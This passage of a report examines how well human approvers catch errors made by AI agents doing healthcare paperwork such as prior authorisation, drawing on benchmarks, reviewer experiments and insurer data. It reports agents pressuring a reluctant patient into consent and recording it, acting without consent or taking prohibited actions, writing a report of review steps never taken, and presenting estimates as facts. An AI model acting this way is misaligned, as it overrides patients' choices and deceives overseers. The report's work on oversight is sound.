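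Where to put a checkpoint depends on why the errors cluster. If some kinds of task are harder for the agent, as the gap between equipment orders and appeals suggests, a hospital can send appeals to a person and check equipment orders more lightly. But an early mistake can also make later steps fail. Bedi and colleagues describe agents that moved on to the insurer's website without the documents they would need there, rarely went back, and used up their allowed steps. A check when the agent leaves the patient record would catch the missing documents. Agents that reliably find information and move documents need a later check, after they decide what to do with the case and before they act.

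### Repeated attempts, long queues and a second agent

Chen and colleagues' *χ-Bench* has 75 tasks, divided equally between prior authorisation requests, payers' reviews of such requests, and care management, in which a nurse contacts patients and offers them a support programme. They ran every task three times with each of 30 combinations of model and software, because one attempt cannot show whether an agent would succeed again.

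The best agent, which also used Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 28.0% of its attempts but passed only 18.7% of the tasks all three times. Its success rate fell to 21.8% when a different AI model re-marked its work. One healthcare worker who had not helped build the benchmark tried 15 of the tasks and completed 13. This suggests that most of the tasks are feasible for a trained person, although the test was small.

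The agent was much more consistent in payer reviews than in care management. It passed 11 of the 25 payer reviews at least once and 10 of them every time. In care management, it passed 12 tasks at least once but only one every time. A payer that tested this agent beforehand would learn which kinds of review it can handle, and could reserve human approval for the rest. The argument for checking every case is stronger in care management, because a successful test would be weak evidence that the next attempt would succeed.

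Across all 30 combinations, every agent failed the same 17 of the 75 tasks on every attempt, which is further evidence that failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Nine of the 17 were new prior authorisation requests for which the marking scheme required a specific set of documents that no agent produced. Some of these failures may therefore reflect the marking more than the quality of the requests.

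Agents did much worse when they had to work through a queue. Chen and colleagues gave two agents all 25 tasks of one type in a single session, and their average success rate fell from about 23% to 3.8%. In the prior authorisation sessions, neither agent submitted a single request. They opened most of the cases, saved partial work and moved on. In the sessions the researchers inspected, a median of 21 cases were open at once. One agent never filled its memory but finished about as few cases as the other, so a shortage of memory does not fully explain this.

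A hospital can avoid this problem by starting a new session for each case. Otherwise nothing would reach the approval step, and staff would discover the problem only from a growing list of unfinished cases.

In another test, one agent prepared requests for a hospital and a second agent reviewed them for a payer. The hospital agent alone had succeeded in 30.4% of attempts on the same 23 tasks, but the two agents together completed none of them. In most cases, the payer agent did not finish the physician's decision. Five tasks required a peer-to-peer call, and neither agent asked for one.

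The success rate fell to zero partly because the marking was stricter, as both agents had to pass every check. The payer agent's model succeeded in 32% of payer reviews on its own. If the two agents succeeded independently of each other, the pair would complete about 10% of the tasks, or two of the 23. The result is a reason for caution about leaving both sides of a request to agents, but 23 tasks are too few to show that such pairs always fail.

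### Correct outcomes reached improperly

An agent can get the right result for a patient and still break rules along the way. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests for this with 47 simulated cases based on real ones from patient advocacy (helping patients obtain care that a clinician has recommended). In one of the real cases, a patient covered by both Medicare and Medicaid needed a new walker. The advocate had to get the patient's permission before acting, find out which plan would pay, get a prescription, and order the walker from a supplier.

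As the agent took each action, the test software checked whether the agent had permission, whether it had confirmed the facts it was using, and whether the action was prohibited. Across 1,974 runs with 14 models, agents reached all the required outcomes in 921. In 254 of those 921 runs (28%), they broke at least one procedural rule. They acted without a necessary permission in 164 runs, relied on unconfirmed information in 126 and took a prohibited action in 88; some runs included more than one of these errors. Most of the missing permissions concerned the patient's consent.

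Counting these violations can change which model looks best. Claude Opus 5 reached every required outcome in 81.6% of its runs, compared with 66.0% for xAI's Grok 4.6, but each model passed all the checks in 52.5% of its runs. A hospital that judged the two only by results would prefer Claude Opus 5 and would not see that more than a third of its successful runs broke a rule.

Vasudevan and colleagues also gave two models a verified route through each case, and one model's success rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and the other's from 44.0% to 97.2%. On the *HealthAdminBench* leaderboard, agents similarly exceeded 90% when given step-by-step instructions for each task. Both results suggest that agents carry out a known procedure much better than they work one out.

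A person could therefore approve the agent's plan before it starts, when a missing permission is still easy to fix. In these tests, though, someone had already worked out a correct route for each case. Doing this for every new patient would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. It is more practical for work that follows the same procedure each time, but a fixed script may also be enough for that work.

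Chen and colleagues found 337 failed attempts in which an agent obtained a patient's consent through pressure. In one, the agent called a man with kidney failure and diabetes to offer a support programme, and he said he was doing fine with his routine. The protocol allowed limited clarification and then required the agent to accept a clear refusal. The agent instead kept changing the offer until he agreed, then recorded that he had consented.

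The benchmark's marking of refusals is questionable. In 15 of the 25 care management tasks, the patient begins by refusing, and the agent passes only if it treats the refusal respectfully and the patient then agrees to join. If the patient keeps refusing and the agent accepts this, as the protocol requires, the agent fails the task. Some of the recorded failures are therefore decisions that an approver should have welcomed, and training an agent to score well on these tasks might teach it to press patients harder.

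### Convincing letters with missing details

A well-written request can still lack something the payer needs. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (Awan and Raza, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 45 invented cases from five medical specialties. Awan and Raza scored the 135 letters out of 12 for qualities such as clinical accuracy, the argument for treatment and the record of earlier treatments. The models averaged between 11.69 and 11.98, and the study detected no invented clinical details in the letters.

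Awan and Raza found consistent gaps in the letters' administrative details. The letters lacked billing codes for the treatment, did not state how long the authorisation should last and had inadequate follow-up plans. These gaps partly reflect the instructions, which included the diagnosis code and full clinical history but no billing codes, and no specific request for the missing details. The lack of clinical errors has a similar explanation, since the models did not have to search a chart for the facts.

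A doctor who checks such a letter may approve it because the medical argument is sound. A billing clerk would be more likely to notice the missing code but might not be able to judge the argument. It takes less work to have software reject any form with an empty required field, which leaves the doctor to check the medical argument.

### Which errors an approver can see

Chen and colleagues sorted 5,886 failed attempts by type of fault, which allows a rough estimate of how much an approver could notice from the finished form alone. The table's judgements about visibility are inferences from those categories and from the other tests, because none of the researchers showed the forms to approvers.

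| Error | Share of *χ-Bench* failures | Could an approver notice it from the final form? | What the approver needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgement, apart from pressured consent | 29.7% | Sometimes, with the right training | Chart and payer's criteria |
| Required step not completed | 23.3% | Rarely, because there may be no final form | List of unfinished cases |
| Agent stopped, looped or ran out of time | 15.6% | No, because there is usually no final form | List of unfinished cases |
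| Misread rule | 13.2% | Only by knowing the rule | Original policy text |
| Wrong or malformed software command | 10.7% | Rarely | Error messages and the state of the case |
| Consent obtained by pressure | 5.7% | No | Recording or transcript of the call |
| Invented fact or result | 0.8% | Rarely | Chart, transcript or receiving system |
| Missing billing code or authorisation period | Not counted separately | Yes | Payer's list of requirements |
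| Action taken without permission | Not counted | No | Consent record and times of each action |

About half of the failures that Chen and colleagues describe involved unfinished steps, stalled agents or faulty commands, and many of these would never produce a form for approval. Nearly all the rest involved a wrong judgement, a misread rule, improper consent or invented information, any of which can appear on a complete and tidy form. A reviewer who sees only the final form is best placed to catch missing details, which account for few of the failures.

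The shares are approximate because an AI model summarized the failed attempts and software sorted many of them by keyword. The figures also combine strong and weak agents, so a hospital using one of the better ones should expect a different mix of errors, probably with fewer faulty commands.

Misread rules are especially easy for a reviewer to miss. If the agent writes that a policy requires four weeks of physiotherapy when it actually requires six, and the chart shows five, the form looks correct. The reviewer will find the mistake only by opening the policy. In the failures that Chen and colleagues attributed to misread rules, agents had opened an average of only 18.5% of the policy documents needed for the correct decision. An approval screen that listed the documents the agent had opened would give the reviewer an early warning.

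An agent's report on its own work can be worse than no report. In one *χ-Bench* attempt, an agent had to take a cataract surgery request through a payer's review. It wrote a report describing the routing, the nurse's review and the physician's sign-off, but it had taken no action in the payer's system. An approver who read only the report would have had no reason to object, but one who looked up the case in the payer's system would have seen the problem immediately.

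Putting the relevant chart page and policy passage beside each claim would help approvers check facts, rules and judgements. It would not show them that the agent had pressured a patient on a call until the patient stopped refusing, or had sent records before the patient agreed. To catch or prevent these errors, the approver has to examine how the agent reached the result or approve the sensitive action before it happens.

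### What simulated tests cannot show about live error rates

A 51.9% success rate does not mean that 48.1% of a hospital's requests will be faulty, because no sensible hospital would use an agent with that error rate for unrestricted work. At that rate, 4,810 of the 10,000 requests in the worked example would contain an error, and approvers who noticed half of them would let 2,405 through.

An agent's error rate in a hospital may differ from its rate on a benchmark partly because the tasks differ. Chen and colleagues selected 75 long and varied tasks from an initial 523. A hospital's queue may contain many simpler requests, and its managers can keep difficult ones away from the agent, so a benchmark score does not measure the error rate on the remaining work.

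*HealthAdminBench* also scores an agent more strictly than an insurer would judge its request. An agent can fail a task because its note leaves out a required detail, even if it submitted a correct request. Judging from the published rates, written documentation accounts for nearly half of the best agent's failed subtasks. The failure rate is a poor measure of harm because it counts omissions that would cause trouble later the same as those that might never affect a patient or payment.

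Other features of the tests could make agents look better than they would in practice. Bedi and colleagues left out security codes, puzzles that block automated visitors, and sessions that expire. Their simulated websites and payer rules also do not change. A real insurer can change a form overnight, and the agent may then make an error that did not appear in earlier tests.

The balance between these effects is unknown, so a hospital cannot correct a benchmark score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The hospital can test the agent on past cases with known outcomes, then have it prepare new requests without submitting them while staff do the same work separately. Comparing the agent's requests with the staff's would give an error rate for the hospital's own patients, software and insurers. Careful random checks after launch would show whether that rate holds.

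The four benchmarks also don't measure how well agents book ordinary appointments or sort patients by urgency. Their results on equipment orders and insurance requests are weak evidence about under-triage, and one under-triaged patient may matter more than dozens of incomplete notes.

None of the tests included a person who approved or rejected the agent's work. The tests can help a hospital anticipate which errors will reach a reviewer, but measuring the share that the reviewer notices requires experiments with people.

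## Experiments on people who check automated work

Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers notice by planting errors in a machine's output, asking people to check it, and counting the errors that remain. In healthcare, such experiments have often involved diagnoses or medicines, but participants in one edited replies to patients' messages, a task close to office work.

### Doctors who edited AI-drafted messages

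Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies and edit them where necessary. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, four of the drafts contained significant errors. One misspelt a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

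PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed an average of two thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. Five noticed the problem with the reply about the child, and only one corrected all four drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits. On average, about two thirds missed each error, so roughly a quarter must have edited the message but left the error in. A hospital therefore can't use the share of drafts that staff edit to measure how many errors they catch.

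In a survey after the task, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. These opinions are understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error and most doctors missed most of the errors in the other four. But staff who miss errors can still be satisfied, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that an approval step works.

Every doctor worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have made similar mistakes without them. A busy doctor can also overlook a possible blood clot in a message when writing the reply from scratch.

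Doctors may also be more selective about AI drafts in their own clinics than in the experiment, where every message came with a draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes live pilots in which clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they did use. Clinicians who ignore poor drafts will send fewer errors, but frequent editing doesn't by itself show that they have removed the errors from the drafts they use.

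### When the machine's answer is wrong

A reviewer can miss an error by not checking the machine's answer, or by checking it and then trusting it over their own judgement. The second mistake is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it.

An influential experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), tested how 27 readers of mammograms responded to suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Of the 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and 45.5% among the most experienced.

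The gap in accuracy between people given right and wrong suggestions may combine help from the right ones with harm from the wrong ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that measured the two effects separately. Correct advice made participants much more likely to be right, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

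Language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. The others could consult recommendations to which the researchers had added deliberate errors in three cases.

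Doctors given only unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). Both groups had unaltered advice on three of the six cases. If they did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

The effect occurred even though all the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and could choose whether to consult the advice. The trial can't show whether the training reduced the effect, because both groups were trained.

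*Black Box Warning* (2023) cites an older study of automated heart tracing readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, a much lower rate than among the mammogram readers, but the error led to unnecessary treatment in 10% of cases.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which an AI tool assisted real patients' consultations with specialists. The researchers found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had the tool's help and those of doctors who didn't, and so no sign that doctors were copying its assessments. This is reassuring about one kind of over-reliance, but comparing notes doesn't show how many of the tool's errors the doctors would have caught.

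Reviewers can also fail to benefit from good advice. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. An approver who overrules an agent that performs better than they do can make the results worse.

Results are better for some narrower tasks. Sánchez also reviews a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants, in which AI support raised breast cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened and cut the reading workload by 44%. People and AI can therefore do better together than people do alone, but the trial tested a whole screening process rather than a person's approval of a finished answer.

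### Checking an agent's finished work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people who supervised a coding agent. Programming is very different from healthcare paperwork, but the arrangement resembles an approval step because the agent does the whole task, an automatic check passes or fails it, and a person decides whether to hand it over.

Each participant had six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two. In another two it was wrong and failed the automatic check, and a comment explained the fault. In the remaining two it was wrong but passed the check. The instructions warned participants that passing the check did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

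Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which the researchers had results, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a fault, and they were only slightly more confident when they fixed one. Asking approvers how confident they are would therefore do little to identify the approvals that need a second look.

In prior authorisation, an insurer's website might accept a form because every required field is filled in. Staff could easily take this acceptance as evidence that the request is correct, even though the website has not checked the answers against the patient's chart.

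Knowledge of the subject seemed to matter more than familiarity with AI. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did. A hospital choosing approvers should probably give more weight to knowledge of the payer's rules than to experience with the agent.

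*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 employees of a large technology company as they used a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants could see the agent's plan, a description of every action, and screenshots, but 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

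In the most common fault, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. This happened in six attempts, and only three participants noticed. An agent could also estimate a missing date in a patient's chart, and the estimate would look just like a recorded fact on the approval screen.

In a later study by the same team, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A sensible list of steps is poor evidence that the agent carried them out correctly. For example, "checked the chart for six weeks of physiotherapy" describes a good procedure even if the agent read the wrong page.

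Watching an agent while it works may prevent some errors that a final approval would miss. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised a web agent were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks. However, they had to split their attention between the agent's written plan and its on-screen actions, and 13 participants said they had to guess why it made its choices.

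Supervising an agent live also takes as long as the agent's work. The agent that fetched breast imaging reports for Schulz and colleagues took 207 seconds per patient. At that speed, watching it handle 10,000 cases would take 575 hours, about as much staff time as the hurried approvals in the worked example.

### Whether a second signature reduces errors

Hospitals had two people check the same work long before they had AI. For some high-risk medicines, a second nurse confirms details such as the patient, drug and dose before the first nurse gives the medicine. Research on this practice is useful for judging whether a second approval of an agent's work would catch many errors that the first missed.

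*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a randomised simulation in which 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines in scenarios with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs. In an independent double-check, each nurse checks the details separately. Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors with a single check and 77.7% with a double-check, which took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

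If two nurses each caught 66.3% of errors and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 88.6%. Under the formula for two checks that tend to miss the same errors, the actual result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between their misses.

Some of the shortfall probably came from social loafing, in which people put in less effort when they share a task. Nurses with less than five years' experience detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when acting as the first checker in a pair. Double-checking did not significantly improve this group's detection rate, which was 73.0% with single checks and 67.0% with double checks. Among experienced nurses, the rate rose from 63.2% with single checks to 82.5% with double checks.

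On hospital wards, a double-check is often less independent than in a simulation. At a children's hospital in Sydney, policy required two nurses to check most medicines independently. Observers watched 3,563 doses covered by the rule and saw a fully independent check for 1% of them. For 92.5%, one nurse had told the other something about what to expect, such as the name of the drug. The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on a check, but the error rate was about the same with or without a double-check.

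*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists several reasons why nurses don't follow double-checking rules, including interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague. It also warns that a record of a completed double-check doesn't prove that the second nurse checked independently. Likewise, a record of two approvals for an insurance request doesn't show whether the second approver read the first one's conclusion before opening the chart.

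Staff may also skip much of the procedure. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a training exercise with planted errors, participants completed a median of one of seven double-check steps. Only 60% noticed that the name on the patient's wristband did not match the electronic record.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, another systematic review, finds too little evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors or harm more than single-checking. The 2026 simulation provides some evidence that double-checking can help, at least with experienced staff.

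A second clinician can be useful in other settings too. 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* describes a randomised trial in which emergency doctors checked each other's cases, which significantly reduced adverse events, mainly near misses.

### Ways to help reviewers find errors

Reviewers can catch far more errors when they are told exactly what to compare. *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, from the US patient-safety organisation ECRI, cites a simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist. Nurses caught 80% of wrong-patient errors when prompted to verify the patient's identity, compared with 15% without the prompt.

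The revised checklist in that simulation also reminded nurses to stop and consider whether the order made sense, but they caught none of the errors of clinical judgement with or without this reminder. The question "Is this request correct?" on an approval screen may be just as ineffective. It would be better to ask the approver to find the date of the last evaluation and compare it with the insurer's six-month limit. Specific prompts like this take little effort to add, but they help approvers find only the errors that someone has anticipated.

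Showing evidence for the agent's answer has had more mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising an agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a written answer with links to screenshots of the evidence, and a requirements list showing which conditions the agent had met and what it had assumed. Twelve people judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each design.

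| Design | Correctly judged wrong answers | Correctly judged right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Answer with linked evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The requirements list did best but took about a third longer. The comparison is rough, because each design came with different tasks and the participants were thinking aloud. Even so, the result makes sense for prior authorisation, because a list of the payer's requirements can draw attention to something missing, while links to evidence lead the reviewer only to what the agent found.

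The researchers then improved the list and tested it with another 12 participants. These participants found errors faster, a moderate effect of 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the original display were, a larger effect of 0.85 standard deviations.

In the worked example, a better screen raised the number of errors caught from 100 to 150 only because approvers still spent 3.5 minutes on each request. If they had halved their reading time, they would still have caught 100. A hospital that improves its approval screen therefore has to decide whether to shorten reviews or catch more errors.

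AI-written explanations are not a dependable substitute for evidence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that these explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. People also defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify.

Warnings about particular cases can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 doctors trained in AI to two groups. All of them diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. That group scored 7.6 percentage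 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

It is unclear whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light contributed more to the effect, because the doctors who saw one also saw the other. The effect might also be smaller with an agent's natural mistakes, because the researchers planted the errors in the experiment, and these may have been easy for other models to detect. Kohli found that different models often make the same natural errors. The traffic light could then show green for a wrong answer, which might make an approver less careful than if there were no signal.

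Another possible safeguard is to ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the AI's. Sánchez describes a pattern of use in which clinicians form their own hypotheses first, treat the AI's output as one piece of evidence and investigate any disagreement. The framework is conceptual and includes no estimate of how many more errors people would catch. Judging first would probably reduce the influence of a wrong suggestion, but it also requires the reviewer to do much of the work the agent was meant to save. A payer could reasonably ask a physician to do this before a denial, but a clinic would gain little from requiring it for every routine booking.

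Asking for fewer checks might make each one more careful. At the Sydney hospital, nurses sometimes chose to double-check medicines that did not require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses than for comparable doses they did not double-check. The nurses may have mostly chosen doses that worried them, or they may have been more careful in general, so the difference doesn't prove that having the choice made their checks more effective.

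*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, suggests the opposite. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked everything. But units with no double-checks did not report significantly more errors than units that checked everything, which is hard to explain if limiting the checks caused the higher error reports. Units with more errors may have introduced targeted checks in response, and some units may report errors more fully.

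Planted test cases can give reviewers practice and feedback. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks. The share of hidden faults that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Everyone received this feedback, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of practice.

The same experiment suggests that extra vigilance can fade quickly. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, but it gives reason to doubt that an occasional test case keeps approvers alert for long. Adding one planted request for every ten real ones would be more likely to keep them alert. For 10,000 real requests, the planted ones would take 58 hours of staff time at 3.5 minutes each.

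More time probably helps, but the experiments do not show by how much. Participants in the coding study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent on the repair. Participants also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking. A hospital that monitors keystrokes to see whether approvers are working could therefore penalise some of the most careful ones.

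Managers may be reluctant to pay for the time that proper checking takes. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per message. If a proper check of the patient's chart adds even one minute, it takes more time than the draft saves.

### Applying the results to administrative work

Errors were far more common in the experiments than in the worked example, where 2% of requests were wrong.

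| Who checked | Share of items with a planted or known error | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors editing messages | 22% | 33% |
| People supervising a coding agent | 33% with a hidden fault | 39% |
| People judging a web agent's answers | 67% | 39% to 65%, depending on the display |
| Nurses checking medicines alone | About 55 per 100 doses | 66% |
| Nurses double-checking medicines | About 55 per 100 doses | 78% |

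People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so approvers might do worse at work than these participants did. They also have to keep checking for months, whereas the nurses' simulations lasted two hours. But approvers at work may be familiar with the patients and the insurers' rules. They may also try harder than people in a simulation, because they know a mistake could harm someone.

The experiments still suggest that the assumptions in the worked example are optimistic. If approvers noticed one third of errors instead of half, they would catch 67 of the 200 and miss 133. Targeted review would then catch more errors if the marked cases contained at least 37% of all errors, down from 56%.

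Careful reviewers may also catch fewer than the 90% of errors assumed in the example. If they caught 66% of the errors in the cases they read, as the nurses who worked alone did, targeted review of the riskiest 10% of requests would catch 93 errors instead of 126. That is still more than the 67 that the hurried approvers would catch. The 5% random sample would catch about seven.

If auditors catch fewer errors than a hospital assumes, the hospital will also underestimate how many errors escaped. The earlier estimate of 111 escaped errors assumed that auditors caught 90% of the errors in the sample. If they caught only 66%, the better estimate would be 151. A hospital should test both its auditors and its approvers with planted errors, or it may conclude that its agent is safer than it is.

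None of these experiments tested medical coders, triage nurses or insurance reviewers. Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, recommend that surgeons attest to AI-assisted reports and that coding suggestions go through the usual validation. They describe these as proposed safeguards, not demonstrated benefits. Their evidence on AI scheduling for operating theatres comes from reviews of predictive models and one simulation, so it doesn't show how often staff who approve a schedule catch its errors.

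How well these findings apply to healthcare administration probably depends on the kind of error. Comparing a patient's name with a record, or a form with a list of required documents, resembles the identity check that improved from 15% to 80% with a specific prompt. Deciding whether the chart shows that a scan is medically necessary is closer to the diagnostic experiments, where a convincing wrong answer lowered doctors' scores. Triage messages can require both kinds of check. The missed ketoacidosis is particularly relevant because a nurse who accepted a similar mistake from a triage agent could leave an urgent case in a routine queue.

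The reviewer's own knowledge of the facts may matter as much as the type of error. *For the record*, a review of AI tools for clinical notes, cites a finding that human review of notes produced by speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common in those notes, and a clinician who has just dictated a sentence knows what it should say. The review adds that omissions may be harder to spot than wrong words, and that clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note.

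An approver in an insurance office often has neither advantage, because errors may be rare and the approver may never have met the patient. The doctor who ordered a scan can quickly tell whether the agent has misdescribed the reason for it, but a clerk would have to search the chart to find the same mistake.

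## Human review in working systems

Experimenters know which answers are wrong because they planted the errors. Hospitals and payers don't have this information, so outsiders have to infer how many errors reviewers missed from records of decisions, appeals, complaints and waiting times. Prior authorisation has the fullest public records because federal rules require many payers to report theirs.

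### Denials and appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have a disability. Its insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorisation requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). They denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

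The appeal figures don't establish what share of all denials were wrong. About 380,000 appeals succeeded, 81% of those filed, but they make up only 9% of all denials, and nobody contested another 3.6 million. The share of wrong denials would be at most about a tenth if the uncontested denials were all correct, and 81% if they were wrong as often as the contested ones.

Doctors probably appeal the cases they expect to win, so the true share is likely to be well below 81%. Some appeals also succeed only because the doctor adds a missing document. The overturn rate can also change without any change in accuracy. For example, it would fall if an insurer made appeals easier and doctors began to contest weaker cases.

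Denial rates are hard to compare too. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests in 2024, Humana 5.8% and Elevance 4.2%. But UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per member, Humana 2.2 and Elevance 3.0, so all three issued about 13 denials per 100 members. An insurer that requires approval more often may be adding requests that it nearly always approves. Sending more easy cases through any approval step lowers the rejection rate, even if reviewers are just as careful as before.

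Wrong approvals hardly appear in these records, because a patient who gets the care has no reason to appeal. Insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full in 2024. If 1% of those approvals were wrong, the wrong approvals would outnumber the denials that insurers reversed on appeal.

The figures also don't separate decisions that software prepared from other decisions. Tahir cites a survey in which 84% of commercial insurers said they used AI tools, though insurers have consistently said they don't use AI to deny requests. If that claim holds for Medicare Advantage, a person made or confirmed each of the 380,000 denials that insurers later reversed.

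### Reading the denials that nobody appealed

A more direct way to find wrong denials is to read a random sample of them, whether or not anyone appealed. The inspector general of the US health department did this for a 2022 report on Medicare Advantage. Coding experts and doctors examined 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019. They found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

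According to KFF, more than 80% of appeals succeeded in the same year. That success rate was at least six times the share of denials that the inspector general's reviewers judged to be wrong.

The report traced many of the wrong denials to two causes. Some insurers applied clinical criteria that Medicare's rules did not contain, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others said a request lacked documents when the records already in the file were enough to support it. A second reviewer could catch the document error by reading the file, but would probably repeat the criteria error because it came from the insurer's own rulebook.

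The review's sample of 250 cases is small, with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The review also predates AI agents and the 2024 requirement that the plans follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare, the version that the government runs itself. If 13% of denials were still wrong in 2024, about 530,000 requests would have been wrongly denied, more than were reversed on appeal. No comparable review of recent denials exists to test this.

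### What payers have had to publish since March 2026

A 2024 federal regulation requires payers in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the federal insurance marketplace to post their approval rates, denial rates and response times every year. The first figures, for 2025, were due by 31 March 2026, according to KFF. Healthcare Dive reports KFF's average denial rates for 14 large insurers, and the Pennsylvania hospital association HAP reports the results of appeals.

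| Type of plan | Standard requests denied | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Marketplace plans | 18% | 43% |

The 12% for Medicare Advantage is an average for standard requests at 14 insurers, while the 7.7% from the year before covers every request that Medicare Advantage insurers reported. The difference is therefore not evidence of a jump.

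Payers do not have to break their prior authorization figures down by service or give reasons for denials, according to *Payers ranked by prior authorization denial rates* from Becker's. KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight* reports that the data are also hard to find, because insurers post them in different places and some spread them over several pages. If a payer began using AI for scans and its scan denials doubled, a total that also includes wheelchairs, surgery and rehabilitation could hide the increase.

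Two additional figures would show much more about human review: how often reviewers change the software's proposals, and how many errors a careful check finds in a random sample of the proposals they accept. The federal rule does not require either figure.

### WISeR: automatic approvals and human denials

Medicare began its trial of AI in prior authorisation, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It applies to 13 services in traditional Medicare, including epidural injections for back pain and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Doctors previously provided most of this care without seeking approval first.

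One private company handles the requests in each state. A doctor's staff upload medical records to the company's website, and its software approves requests that meet the criteria. Humata Health runs the programme in Oklahoma. Its chief executive, Jeremy Friese, told the public radio station KGOU (2026) that doctors and nurses review requests that lack information or are borderline. Medicare's rules require a clinician to review every denial, but the software can approve a request by itself.

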